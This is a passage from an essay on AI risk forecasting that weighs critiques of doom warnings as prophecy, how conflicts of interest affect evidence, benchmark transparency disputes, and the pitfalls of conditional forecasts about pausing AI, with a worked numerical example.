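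James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses on the word "inevitable" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. He thinks that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and leave the decision to a small group of technologists. This is a serious objection to Altman's "unstoppable" future and Kurzweil's "destiny", but it has less force against Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares, whose warnings are conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they want nobody to build it.

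In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had asked remarkably little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. That criticism is fair. Ball also says that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities, but both need examining, because a frame can serve the industry's interests and still contain a true claim about risk.

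### Forecasts as religion

Recht calls the people around him in the San Francisco Bay Area who warn about AI a "millenarian death cult". Millenarians expect an upheaval to sweep away a corrupt world and bring in a perfect one. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council describes a typical structure for such beliefs, which starts with people who are deeply discontented with the present. The essay distinguishes these beliefs from gentler "millennialist" ones, in which the perfect age arrives peacefully. Jon Lindsay (2025) makes a similar comparison in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (eschatology is the study of last things, such as the end of the world). He says the excitement about AGI makes him suspicious and that people can't agree on what AGI is.

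The comparison with religious prophecy fits the promises about AI better than the warnings. Altman promises abundance and Musk promises a world without compulsory work, both of which resemble a peaceful millennium. In Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, nobody reaches paradise, and those who believe the warning die along with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask governments to prevent the event, whereas people who expect a divine plan usually prepare for it.

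A forecast can fit the pattern of prophecy perfectly and still be true. An account of nuclear war, with fire from the sky and a few survivors in a ruined world, would have sounded like the Book of Revelation to a reader in 1900, yet nuclear weapons are real. The resemblance does show that people tell stories like this whether or not they have evidence. If people are about as likely to tell the story without evidence as with it, the fact that many are telling it should hardly change anyone's mind. The resemblance doesn't affect the strength of the evidence from experiments on AI systems.

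### What a motive is worth

A similar calculation works for people with something to gain. Suppose an executive has a 95% chance of announcing that a product will transform medicine if it will, and an 80% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a listener who started at even odds should move to 54%. If a speaker with nothing to sell has an 80% chance of saying the same thing if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, the listener should move to 80%. A conflict of interest therefore makes a person's claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim evidence for the opposite.

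It is often hard to tell whether a forecaster stands to gain from a warning, since frightening talk might impress investors but might also bring regulation. Véliz writes about tech executives whose companies are about to go public, but Hubinger and Coxon were researchers. People who give up something to deliver a warning probably believe it. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

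When an employee of a leading AI laboratory resigns in alarm, the resignation is good evidence that the employee is sincere but fairly weak evidence that AI is dangerous. These laboratories employ thousands of people, so at least one was likely to resign in alarm even if the danger was small. The evidence would be stronger if a large share of the staff who know most about the risks left for the same reason, especially if they could show others what had alarmed them.

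Forecasters with something to gain have sometimes been accurate, as Anthropic was about coding, and company leaders have generally predicted capabilities only a little too early. Their critics have interests too. Véliz, who advises readers to ask who benefits from a prediction, had a new book about prophecy to sell. That is no reason to think she is wrong, and the people she criticises should be judged by the same standard.

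Conflicts of interest justify asking for evidence that outsiders can check. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases that show why. OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. In the second case, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one people could download. Neither case proves that the models were bad, but in both, outsiders lacked the information they needed to judge the scores.

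People who make influential forecasts should disclose their shareholdings and funding, and someone else should write the resolution criteria and measure the result. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. If a company keeps the evidence for its forecast secret, officials can reasonably refuse to base a law on its word alone.

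### If governments pause AI

Many reflexive forecasts cause trouble because the forecaster doesn't specify how people will respond. A forecaster can instead publish one figure for each response, for example a 10% risk if governments do nothing and a 2% risk if they require strict testing. Publishing these figures may change what governments do without changing either figure. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind.

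Only one of the two figures can ever be checked, because if governments require testing, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Someone who badly wants the tests could therefore claim that the risk without them is 50%, and if this frightened officials into requiring them, the forecast would never be scored. Independent forecasters and a track record on similar questions can reduce this temptation but can't remove it.

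A second problem arises even if everyone is honest. The answer to "If governments pause AI, what is the chance of a catastrophe?" depends partly on why they would pause, not only on what the pause would do. Governments are more likely to pause AI after something has gone badly wrong, and the same dangerous systems that frightened them may go on to cause a catastrophe. Alexander illustrates this with an American election. Suppose that in 2025 somebody asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and then continue into the following year. The forecast would be correct whether or not voting for Democrats harms the economy.

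The effect can be large enough to make a good policy look terrible. In this invented example, a pause always halves the risk:

| | Share of possible futures | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI scare | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No scare | 80% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Governments pause in 20% of all futures. Four-fifths of those futures have had a scare, so the average risk given a pause is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. Most futures without a pause also have no scare, and the average risk there is 2.9%. An official who read only these two correct forecasts would conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk. To find the policy's effect, the official should compare the same mixture of futures with and without a pause. The risk would be 2.8% if governments paused in every future and 5.6% if they paused in none.

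Drawing on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander suggests building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. The forecaster adds other variables that might drive both the policy and the outcome, such as a war or the state of the economy, and checks whether the policy still makes a difference when those variables are held constant. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but an AI forecaster could work through them at modest cost. At least one company is already trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

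More computing power can't guarantee that the list includes the right variables. If forecasters overlook whatever frightened the government, the answer will still be misleading. They can also include too many variables. A pause would work partly by keeping AI less capable, so a forecaster who compares only futures with equally capable AI in 2030 would miss part of the pause's benefit.

AI forecasters also have to master ordinary conditional questions first. When the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on these questions than on unconditional ones, and its researchers think the AIs are still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times to see what the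 decision caused. Success in Freeciv would show that an AI can tell causes from coincidences in a world with known rules, but researchers cannot check forecasts about a pause in 2027 this way, because they cannot replay the year with and without one.
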